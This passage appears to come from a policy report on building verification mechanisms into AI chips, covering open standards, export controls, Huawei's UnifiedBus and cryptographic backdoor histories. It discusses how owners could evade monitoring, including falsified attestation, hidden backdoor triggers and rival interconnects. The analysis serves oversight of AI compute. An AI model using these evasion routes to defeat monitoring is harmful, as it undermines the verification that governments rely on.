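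A standards body's membership had more influence on where the work took place and what the monitoring function could do. Telephone companies and their suppliers wrote J-STD-025, which included a location function but left out the FBI's nine additions. The IETF, whose participants come from many countries and take part as individuals, refused altogether. Each time, supporters of monitoring then found or formed a more willing group. A government that wanted a usage meter in Ultra Ethernet could meet a similar refusal, because the consortium's charter limits it to making products work together. The government could go to another body, but the resulting standard would probably have little effect unless a law or large customers required it.

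Buyers' interests largely determined the speed of adoption. Carriers had no commercial use for wiretap software, so they sought deadline extensions and left the software switched off. Compliance was highest on newer mobile equipment, which carriers were buying anyway. These are only three cases, and they differ in many other ways, so they cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

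Like telephone equipment, AI chips have several manufacturers and shared interfaces, and lawmakers may again be tempted to let the industry write the standard. Under CALEA, that approach led to years of argument about which functions the law required. The Chip Security Act would avoid some of that argument because the Commerce Department would choose the mechanisms itself. Existing export-control law also exempts many agency decisions from the kind of court review that the FCC faced, but whether that exemption applied would depend on the act's final text.

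Because there are few chip factories, regulators could find out how many chips a manufacturer had made with a given mechanism. The FBI never knew how many switches complied with CALEA. But owners may not use a function even if only a few manufacturers build it. Five manufacturers supplied the FCC's cost estimates, while about 1,000 carriers received extensions in 2000. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could have a similar problem, since each operator has to install it. A function in the chip's firmware that was on by default would not need to be installed by operators.

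AI chips are also expensive, and companies replace them quickly. Adding $100 of security hardware to a $25,000 accelerator would raise its price by 0.4 per cent. If Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how soon older chips would drop out of use is right, new functions could spread faster than they did in landline networks. But the high price also gives smugglers and rival governments more reason to spend money on defeating the security hardware.

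Export licences give governments more leverage than CALEA did. The FBI could only sue a carrier after it had failed to comply, and never sued one. BIS can refuse to let a chip leave the country until the seller has met its conditions. It does not have this leverage over chips that stay in the United States or that foreign companies design and make without US technology.

The comparison with wiretapping is weakest on who might cheat. The carrier controls the wiretapping equipment and usually cooperates, and the suspect has no access to it, whereas the suspect may own an AI chip. The IETF warned in 2000 that wiretapping would be less useful against "an alerted and technically competent adversary", and a government hiding a large training run would fit that description. CALEA's functions did not have to withstand attacks by the carriers that operated them, so their success on newer mobile networks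 is weak evidence that a usage meter would withstand tampering by a data centre's operator.

However, AI chip monitoring does not have to be secret. The IETF defines wiretapping as sending information to a third party without the knowledge of the people communicating, so a usage report that the chip's owner can read before it goes to a regulator would not count. The IETF's concerns about complexity and differing national laws would still apply, but a standards body could support such a report without hiding a function from users.

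## Do open standards make the mechanisms easier to route around?

Open standards make some kinds of evasion easier, mainly because a new manufacturer can build accelerators that work with equipment customers already own. They matter much less to a country that builds its own complete systems, as China is doing. Published specifications don't remove China's main obstacles, which are advanced manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an accelerator.

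### Buying from a maker outside the rule

If every accelerator exported from the United States had to have a location check, a buyer could avoid it by choosing a chip from a company that US law does not reach. This is difficult if the buyer's other equipment uses NVLink, because Nvidia decides whose chips may connect and has to obey US law. If the equipment uses UALink, another company can build a compatible chip from the specification.

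That company would not even need its own networking engineers. Innosilicon, a Chinese chip-design firm, sells ready-made UALink circuits that other firms can put in their accelerators. Innosilicon said in June 2026 that the circuits suit all types of accelerator and that worldwide licensing of a faster version would begin in the second half of the year (Design & Reuse, *INNOSILICON Unveils Full Suite of High-Speed UALink IP*).

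However, compatibility only helps buyers who want to mix equipment from different vendors. A buyer who orders a whole pod from Huawei doesn't need it to work with American switches or accelerators, so an open American interface makes no difference to that buyer.

A regulator can also keep unapproved chips out of a group of approved accelerators that uses an open interface, if the accelerators require a certificate before exchanging data, as HDCP equipment requires a valid key. The maker of the unapproved chips could still sell chips that connect to one another.

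US law does apply to some foreign chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with US technology. The warning matters to companies that do business in the United States, but much less to Chinese buyers.

### Leaving out the optional features

Nvidia could require manufacturers to include a governance feature in NVLink as a condition of every licence. An open standard can leave manufacturers much more freedom. RISC-V, for example, has a small compulsory core, and most other functions, including vector operations useful for AI, are optional extensions. Companies may also add their own.

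The share of manufacturers that adopted an optional usage meter would be a poor measure of its success, because even if nine out of ten included it, the buyers who most wanted to avoid it could all buy from the tenth.

One remedy is for compliant devices to refuse connections from devices without the feature. But an accelerator could send correctly formed messages while its meter recorded nothing, much as a server using ETSI's variant of TLS can still connect to an ordinary browser. To prevent this, the standard would have to require a certificate from someone who had tested the meter, and that requirement would cut off older equipment without a certificate.

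### What US export rules allow

US export rules restrict transfers of technology as well as goods, but they do not cover published information. Information counts as published if the public can obtain it and is free to share it. Several organisations asked whether this included standards available only to paying members. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) replied that cost and membership do not matter, provided that any interested member of the public could pay and join. UALink's $3,000 fee for seeing its finished specifications is therefore unlikely to bring them under export control.

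Unfinished standards caused more trouble. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive US goods or technology without a licence. Huawei kept attending standards meetings, and US companies were unsure what they could say there. In 2020 the BIS rule *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* let US companies share low-level technology with Huawei and 114 affiliates without a licence. BIS later widened the permission twice.

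| Date | Who could receive the technology | What US companies could share | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | What was necessary to develop 5G standards | A recognised standards body, under a temporary licence |
| June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology | A body that met the White House's definition of voluntary consensus |
| September 2022 | Most companies on the Entity List | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption technology | An intention to publish the standard |
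| July 2024 | Anyone, because such sharing fell outside the export rules | The same | A published standard, or an intention to publish one |

"Low-level" here means technology that is not on the US control list, or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. A Chinese company can therefore read the finished specification, see drafts, discuss how to encrypt a link and take part in conformance tests. It cannot use a standards meeting to obtain an advanced accelerator, its detailed design, or controlled manufacturing technology.

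The export rules control what leaves the United States, so they place few limits on what Chinese companies contribute to standards. Chinese members can propose text and vote on it if the standards body's rules allow. Alibaba has a seat on UALink's board, and Huawei belongs to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium despite being on the Entity List.

The 2024 revision also removed a phrase that had limited the permission to standards "with which compliance is not mandatory". American and Chinese engineers could now work together on a location protocol that a law would later make compulsory, as long as they meant to publish it and shared only low-level technology.

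The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the rules because it thought the earlier versions had backfired. It said US companies had stopped sharing information in some international bodies, and those bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that listed companies, if excluded, might write competing standards and not report security flaws they found. The evidence for all this is thin, because BIS received nine relevant comments, several of them from standards organisations with an interest in looser rules, and gave no figures for lost participation. But the warning about security flaws matters for attestation, where an unreported flaw could let an owner falsify a chip's reports.

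The government has more control over an interface that is unpublished. Nvidia would need a licence to give Huawei any controlled NVLink technology, but Huawei still developed its own interconnect.

### Adopting a rival national standard

China has tried before to replace the security part of a foreign standard. In 2003, the government issued WAPI, an alternative to the security used in Wi-Fi, and planned to require it in all wireless equipment sold in China. The encryption method was secret, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of a few approved Chinese companies to use it. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China, the US government objected, and in April 2004 China agreed to suspend the requirement.

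China then submitted WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2006 ISO's national members rejected it and approved the security standard that Wi-Fi equipment already used. WAPI survived inside China, where from 2009 regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, so manufacturers put both standards in the same phone.

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a root of trust for personal computers, and the Trusted Computing Group publishes its specification. China restricted foreign encryption products, and in 2007 its cryptography regulator published an alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module. It kept much of the TPM's structure but used Chinese encryption methods. The next major version of the TPM let manufacturers choose among encryption methods, including Chinese ones, which reduced the need for a completely separate design.

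In both cases, China could replace one part of a published standard and keep the rest. WAPI used the same radio signals as ordinary Wi-Fi. A country that disliked a usage meter in UALink could remove it, substitute its own security and still use the connectors and message formats. With a proprietary interface, it would have to reverse-engineer the parts it wanted to keep or design everything itself.

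A rival interconnect also depends less on international adoption than WAPI did. Laptops have to connect to wireless equipment around the world, so a security standard used in only one country is inconvenient. The accelerators in a pod only have to connect to one another, and one company often supplies them all, so ISO's approval would add little.

### Huawei's UnifiedBus

Huawei's interconnect, UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese), is the closest current equivalent. It connects accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and storage with one protocol in place of more than ten. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, released the version 2.0 specifications in September 2025 in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). Verdict reported that the company hoped partners would build compatible products and create "an open UnifiedBus ecosystem". Version 2.0.1 followed on 30 May 2026,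 according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)*.

UnifiedBus can reasonably be described as either open or proprietary. Architects' Tech Alliance presents it as an open alternative to NVLink, while ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) calls it proprietary. Other companies can read the specification, but Huawei created the protocol and leads its development.

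Its pods can be much larger than those built with NVLink or UALink, which allow 576 and 1,024 accelerators.

| Huawei pod | Maximum number of accelerators | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 | 384 Ascend 910C | More than 1,000 pods deployed by September 2026 |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | Ascend 950 pods in commercial use by September 2026 |
| Ascend 960 pod | 4,096 | Announced in September 2026 |
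| Atlas 960 | 15,488 | Announced in 2025 for the end of 2027 |

The deployment figures are Huawei's own, as reported in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). In September 2025, Xu said there were more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 pods, serving over 20 customers, so the number of pods more than tripled in a year.

Maximum sizes are weak evidence of what customers have installed. The Atlas 950 system that Huawei planned to demonstrate in October 2026 had 1,024 accelerators in 16 cabinets, an eighth of the maximum, according to ChinaTechNews. Huawei also says UnifiedBus can join a million accelerators in one cluster, but this is the protocol's capacity, not the size of an existing system.

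Evidence that other accelerator makers have adopted UnifiedBus is harder to find. 财经网's *以灵衢互联为核心，打造集群与超节点协同的新计算架构* (2026), which reproduces a Huawei release, reports that more than 50 customers, partners and universities helped write software libraries, but names no other company whose accelerators use the protocol. In 钛媒体's *对话徐直军*, an interview from the same month, Xu complained that the audience for the 2025 speech had focused on the chips and that nobody had noticed UnifiedBus.

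Huawei's competitors have also been building large systems. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing supplier at a Shanghai conference in July showed its own pod products. Sugon showed a domestically produced cluster with 100,000 accelerators. Publishing the UnifiedBus specification has not yet given China a common interconnect. Most of UnifiedBus's known growth comes from sales of Huawei's own pods, which Huawei could have built without publishing the specification.

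### Moving the standards body

A standards body can move abroad if its members fear the laws of its home country. The RISC-V Foundation was a US non-profit with many foreign members, including Chinese companies. In 2019 it announced a move to Switzerland because members worried that trade disputes could interrupt their work, although US restrictions had not yet affected it. It became RISC-V International, a Swiss association, in March 2020.

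The move did little to change the legal position of the specification, which was already public and so outside US export rules. American members remained subject to those rules wherever the association had its office. But the move did make it harder for Washington to order the association to expel a Chinese member or stop distributing new versions of the specification.

In October 2023, several members of the US Congress from both parties called for restrictions on American work on RISC-V. One proposal would have required Americans to obtain an export licence before working on it with Chinese organisations. In April 2024, the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the risks. But three months later, BIS loosened its export rules by removing low-level standards work from them.

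Openness matters more for this route than for the others. A consortium can move to another country with some legal work, because it has few employees and no factories, and its main product is a document that its members already have. To take NVLink out of reach of US law, Nvidia would have to move much of its engineering and many of its patents, and it would still need American customers.

UALink and Ultra Ethernet are based in the United States and could consider a similar move if their foreign members strongly disliked a mandate. Most of their leading members are American, though, and would still have to put the required mechanism in any chips that US law covered. A move would mainly weaken a policy that relied on the consortia to enforce their own rules, for example by refusing to certify products without a usage meter.

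### A specification is not a chip

Even so, open interconnect standards may not help anyone evade a rule, because a company with a specification still has to make the chips. For example, JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, published the first standard for high-bandwidth memory in 2013, but more than a decade later SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still made almost all of the world's supply. The difficult part is stacking thin memory chips and connecting them through thousands of tiny vertical channels without ruining too many of them.

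The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Memory and processors were still holding back Chinese AI chips in July 2026, according to a broker's report summarised in 中财网's *华为万卡超节点强势跃迁 灵衢UB2.0重塑AI算力格局* (2026). Huawei's Xu repeated in 2025 that mainland China would lag in manufacturing "for a relatively long time", and presented large pods as a way to get enough computing power from the available factories.

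In effect, Huawei uses more chips to make up for weaker ones. A full Atlas 950 pod uses 8,192 accelerators to perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about as many as 4,000 H100s. Better connections make this strategy more practical. Huawei says that UnifiedBus raises the utilisation of a 100,000-accelerator cluster from 20 to 35 per cent (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If that is right, the cluster does as much useful work as 175,000 of the same accelerators would with older connections. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it shows how an interconnect can partly substitute for chips.

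The same applies to memory. *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026), which reproduces a Huawei press release, describes accelerators using ordinary memory elsewhere in the pod as a second store. Huawei says this reduces the HBM each accelerator needs for training models with 10 trillion parameters. Ordinary memory is slower than HBM, so it can hold only some of the data.

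How many accelerators China can make is uncertain. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei then added roughly 700 Atlas 900 A3 pods between September 2025 and September 2026. With up to 384 accelerators each, they could hold about 269,000 in total. The two figures cover different periods, and the second counts chips deployed rather than produced. When the research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C in 2025, it found processor parts made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei may have built many of those pods with stockpiled foreign parts.

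Even so, 1,000 full pods would contain only 384,000 accelerators, about 2 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data. That is as many as 47 Atlas 950 pods hold. A cluster of a million accelerators would be 2.6 times as large.

There are signs of progress. Huawei has designed two kinds of HBM for the Ascend 950 series. The training version has 144 gigabytes per accelerator, compared with 80 for an H100, and can transfer 4 terabytes per second. Xu did not say in the speech who would manufacture the memory. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, was also reported in 2025 to be developing HBM. In 2025 Huawei planned to launch its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, in the last quarter of 2027, but TechNode reports that the first version is now due in the first quarter of that year. The earlier date suggests that design work is going well, though it does not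 show how many working chips the factories can produce.

Controls on manufacturing equipment and memory arguably do more to limit this route than secrecy about interconnects. That would change if Chinese factories caught up, because several new manufacturers could then quickly adopt a published interconnect instead of each developing its own.

### Do mandates push buyers away?

A mandate may itself encourage buyers to look for alternatives. The nearest evidence is from China. In July 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors and cited American tracking proposals. Two months later, according to press reports, it told large companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Huawei's deployments then grew quickly.

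Little of that growth can be attributed to fear of tracking. The Chinese government already wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and US rules prevented them from buying Nvidia's best ones. Chinese buyers had lost legal access to the A800 and H800 in 2023, well before Congress considered a location mandate. No country had yet required location checks on AI chips, so there were no before-and-after sales figures to compare.

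Commercial satellites are an older comparison. In 1999 the United States began controlling their export as strictly as weapons exports. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded with satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and some of its customers launched them on Chinese rockets. US manufacturers lost market share, although a weak market and stronger European competition probably contributed. Congress allowed looser controls in a law signed in January 2013. It also emerged that year that some parts in the European satellites had needed a US licence, but their American supplier had misclassified them. Buyers will look for suppliers that a burdensome rule doesn't cover, but removing all American technology from a complex product can be hard.

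The effect would probably depend on how much the mechanism restricted the buyer. A location check barely restricts an honest data centre, but a cluster-size limit removes a capability the buyer may have wanted. A Huawei pod without the limit would look more attractive, even if each accelerator were slower.

Under an export rule, a customer who switches to Huawei is mainly a lost sale, since the US government can still deny that customer the best US chips. Under a treaty, the switch is a more serious problem, because inspectors would have to account for Huawei's accelerators too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists getting secure designs adopted in leading chips among its unsolved problems. It also describes methods that do not depend on the chipmaker, including devices that monitor network traffic, power sensors, staff interviews and whistleblower protections. Some of the monitoring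 devices could work with existing chips from any manufacturer, whether their interconnect is open or proprietary. But inspectors would have to know that a data centre existed, and the host government would have to let them in.

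## Does publishing a design make a mechanism more trustworthy?

Publishing a design makes it easier for outsiders to find flaws and hidden functions, which gives buyers and foreign governments some reason to trust the mechanism. But a published design doesn't prove that the manufacturer followed it when making a particular chip.

Both parties to a check need to trust the mechanism. A buyer wants to know that a usage meter or location check gives nobody a hidden way to spy on its work or switch off its chips. A regulator wants to know that neither the owner nor the manufacturer has rigged the reports. Under a treaty between rivals, each government would need both assurances, because it would have to run chips with the mechanism in its own data centres and accept the evidence from the other side's.

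### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulators cited unnamed US experts for the claim that Nvidia could already track, locate and remotely disable its chips.

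The summons also followed calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, which Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May, had not advanced, so the regulators were partly objecting to a function that no law yet required.

After denying that its chips had backdoors, Nvidia published a longer reply in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. David Reber Jr., who wrote it, accepts optional software that the user controls, such as "find my phone" features, but calls a kill switch wired into a chip "a permanent flaw".

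As reassurance to foreign buyers, the reply relies on Nvidia's word. Reber recommends "independent validation" but names nobody who has validated the H20.

On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. The notices went out over several weeks, so some may have preceded Nvidia's reply. An open design might not have changed the authorities' minds, because China also wanted to promote its own chips. It would have been more useful to buyers in countries with no chip industry to protect, who could have asked their own experts to examine it.

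### What outsiders can check

An attestation specification defines which messages a chip must answer, what the answers contain and which cryptography protects them. A reader could confirm, for example, that a location protocol requires a signed reply but no usage data. But the reader could not rule out that a chip also answers other messages. SPDM, the standard for attestation between components, lets manufacturers define their own messages.

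An open-source design includes the circuits and often the firmware, so a reader can trace everything that has access to the secret key and look for undocumented commands. Anyone can do this with Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, but the design of the accelerator around it is usually secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to the functions it is supposed to protect.

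Engineers can test a finished chip by sending it messages and measuring how it behaves, but these tests reveal only what the chip does under the conditions they try. If a backdoor opened only when the chip received one particular 128-bit number, testers would have about 3.4 × 10^38 numbers to try.

Firmware updates can also make an earlier review obsolete. In the flexHEG design, which adds a guarantee processor to each AI chip, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever signs these updates could therefore disable chips by not issuing one. An open design would make this power visible, but a buyer might still object to it. Nvidia opposes controls that work without the user's "knowledge and consent", and publishing a design would inform users without obtaining their consent. Petrie and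 colleagues would address this by letting the parties choose who controls the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree.

### From a published design to a finished chip

A reader can often compile published source code and check that the result is identical to the program on sale. There is no equally simple way to check a chip against its published design. Design software turns a description of the circuits into a list of connected components, and then into a layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory will print. Other companies may package the chip and load its first firmware. Someone could add a hidden function at any of these stages.

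An inspector could rerun the design software and compare the layouts, but the software can produce different results each time, and a modern chip design may need 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel. The inspector can't rely on attestation either, because the chip's firmware measures itself, so malicious firmware could report the hash of a benign version.

The most direct way to inspect a chip is to remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuits. Chipmakers already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer or by examining only the part that handles security.

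This destroys the chips, so inspectors can check only a sample. As in the earlier data-centre audit example, 300 random samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching a change that affects 1 per cent of the chips. At $30,000 per chip, those samples would cost $9 million, not counting the laboratory work. If only one chip in 10,000 is altered, inspectors need 30,000 samples for the same chance of catching it, which would cost $900 million.

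Sampling therefore suits a regulator better than a buyer who fears espionage. A developer would need thousands of altered chips to hide a large training run, and a modest sample would probably reveal them. But a single altered chip in the right server might be enough to steal a valuable model. Altering a few chips at the factory is expensive, because chips of the same model normally share printing masks. Swapping chips during assembly or shipping would be easier.

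### Problems that openness does not solve

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six challenges to relying on security features inside AI chips. The paper doesn't rate how well openness would address each one, but its explanations suggest the answers in the last column.

| Challenge | Reason for concern | Would an open design help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel root of trust that had a high security certification | Yes, because more people could look for flaws |
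| Poor security practices | Chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products | Yes, if somebody pays the experts |
| Conflict with performance | Security features can slow a chip or delay its release | Very little |
| Untrusted suppliers | A rival country's companies may design or make the chip | Partly, because inspectors would know what the chip should contain |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building and the network | Very little |
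| Difficulty of repair | Manufacturers usually cannot fix flaws in circuits after making the chip | Only if experts find the flaws before production |

The last challenge could be extremely expensive. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

The paper also describes verification that does not require trusting the AI chip. The evidence would come from network taps, which record a sample of the data that chips exchange, or from physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

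Openness is more useful for network taps and sensors than for accelerators. Two governments could jointly develop a simple monitoring device, publish its whole design and watch its manufacture. They could also disconnect it from the internet so it could not easily send secrets abroad. Publishing a complete accelerator design would give away much more commercially valuable information.

The governments could check the recorded data by building a small "trusted cluster" to rerun random parts of a declared training run. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, while the inspected side would control the room and everything that left it. Neither side would have to rely on the other's chips to protect its secrets or produce accurate results.

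These methods also have weaknesses. Encryption and proprietary links limit what a tap can read, as they do for flexHEG interlocks. Sensors give approximate results and could miss a small undeclared run. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and fewer people may know as AI takes over more of the development work.

### The Clipper chip

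Cryptography offers better evidence about the effects of publication, because governments have been involved in both secret and public standards. In 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which was designed to encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the chip's encryption algorithm, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call.

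The government kept Skipjack secret but let five outside cryptographers examine it. In July 1993 they reported that they saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut to break it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in another part of the system.

Each encrypted conversation included a field that police needed to recover its key. The receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a computer could try false fields until one passed the check. The user would then have the chip's strong encryption, but police could not recover the key. Blaze did not need to know how Skipjack worked, because the flaw was in the rules for using it. The invited experts had been asked a narrower question, which did not settle whether police access would work.

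The government declassified Skipjack in 1998. Cryptographers soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not on the full algorithm. By then Clipper had failed, because few private customers had bought it. The government was the main buyer of the best-known product that used it, an AT&T telephone device.

NVIDIA reasonably cites the Clipper chip as evidence that built-in government access undermines confidence in a product. Customers already knew that the government would hold the keys, so publishing the algorithm would not have removed their main reason to avoid the chip.

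### A published backdoor

The US standards agency NIST published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys. The generator used two constants, *P* and *Q*, both points on an elliptic curve. These curves have their own form of arithmetic, in which multiplying a point by a secret number is easy but working backwards from the result to find the number is practically impossible.

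At each step, the generator multiplied both constants by a secret number *r*. It used most of *rQ* as its output and *rP* to produce its next secret. Suppose that whoever chose the constants knew a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. Then:

*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*

Someone who knew *e* could use the output to calculate the next secret and predict every number that followed. Nobody else could find *e* from the published constants.

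Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in August 2007, little more than a year after publication. They could show that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone knew *e*. The standard remained in force until 2013, when press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. NIST then advised against using the generator, and withdrew its recommendation in April 2014. Cook (2026) states in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

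Publication let outsiders find the problem quickly, but nobody had to act on it, and companies kept using the generator for years after the warning. NIST could have required the designers to show how they had chosen the constants, or to replace them with constants generated by a public procedure.

The backdoor's designers also could not keep others from exploiting the same weakness. In December 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers compared versions of the firmware and found that someone had replaced Juniper's own value of *Q*. Whoever chose the new value could probably decrypt customers' traffic. Reading the public standard would not have revealed this change, because it was only in the product.

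### The unexplained seeds

NIST's standard elliptic curves had a similar problem. NIST published them in 2000 for use in digital signatures, including the kind many devices now use for attestation. The designers had derived each curve from the hash of a starting number, or seed. This made it impractical to choose a curve first and then find a seed for it, but someone could have tried many seeds and kept one that produced a secretly weak curve.

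The NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification" (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). In a popular story, the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas had made them from joke sentences, such as one asking for a pay rise, and then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023, and nobody could find a record.

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the date and time. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with a separate program. The seed for the widely used P-256 curve came from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

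This leaves very little room for a backdoor. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves by searching through about 2^70 seeds. Valsorda considers how many choices the NSA could have had if it had been free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time:

63,072,000 seconds × 16 ≈ 1.0 billion ≈ 2^30

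That is about a trillionth of what Bernstein and Lange's method needed. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA used, which remains unexplained. Valsorda's allowance for 16 curves is meant to cover this discrepancy.

Before this discovery, the curves and Dual_EC_DRBG looked similar to an outsider because both were public standards with unexplained constants from the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG had a backdoor and the curves almost certainly did not, but readers could not tell this from the standards, which did not explain how the NSA had chosen the constants. A record from 1997 of how the curves' constants were chosen would have taken almost no effort and prevented most of the suspicion.

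Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, because decades of study had found no weakness. But Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust", and Valsorda thinks it harmed confidence in sound systems. Competitors can also benefit from suspicion. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, write that supporters of RSA, a rival signature method, accused the NSA of putting a backdoor in an earlier signature standard. A chipmaker with a rival product would have a similar reason to cast doubt on a governance mechanism, so the mechanism's designers should record the origin of every constant from the start.

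### Does openness help attackers?

Security engineers usually hold that a system should remain safe even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a design may show attackers where to look, but a key is easier to change than a design, and secrets about a product with many engineers and suppliers tend to leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions reports that much of the leading AI chip technology has already been stolen. The governments most capable of attacking a chip may therefore have its unpublished design when honest reviewers do not.

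Openness also attracts reviewers. One expert told the paper's researchers about a hardware security laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its developers are more willing to fix problems. This is one anecdote, but it fits the complaint that chipmakers seldom invite outside testing.

AI now makes early review more productive. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature method intended to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers had published it before anyone relied on it, so the discovery affected no working products. If a manufacturer had built a secret equivalent into millions of chips, an attacker could have found the same weakness years later.

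The reply is less convincing for hardware already on sale, where publication might expose a flaw that nobody can repair. It is also less convincing for physical defences than for cryptography, because knowing exactly where a tamper sensor sits could save an attacker time even if the design is good. Manufacturers should therefore publish well before production and pay outsiders to attack prototypes.

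Publishing a design also doesn't require publishing every attack on it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) defends testing by arguing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Yet the two companies are withholding their methods for attacking cryptography already in use, to give defenders time to replace it.

### Replacing the cryptography

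The joint statement also shows why a chip standard should not depend permanently on one cryptographic method. While testing unreleased AI models, each company independently found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. The flaws had been there from the start, but decades of public study had missed them. The flaws do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

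The companies named no algorithms, so we cannot conclude that chip attestation is affected. They say the public faces no immediate threat, but they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, they and six other technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster transition, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

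Unlike websites, accelerators may not be able to change their cryptography with a software update, because a chip's first startup code is often in memory that nobody can rewrite. If that code accepts only one signature method and someone breaks that method, an attacker could sign malicious firmware that the chip would treat as genuine. The chip's attestations could then no longer be trusted, and the owner might have to replace it.

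A standard can reduce this risk by labelling the cryptographic method in each message and requiring chips to support more than one. The chips also need spare memory because post-quantum signatures are larger. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature method, takes 2,420. The larger signatures would raise the earlier estimate for daily location checks on 20 million chips from 100 to about 340 gigabytes a day, which is still manageable. A security block with too little memory or no way to run the new method would be much harder to fix.

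A choice of cryptographic methods would also help countries that distrust one another's cryptography, as it did with the Trusted Platform Module. Verifiers would need to be able to refuse methods they considered broken. Otherwise, an attacker could ask a chip to use the weakest method it still supported.

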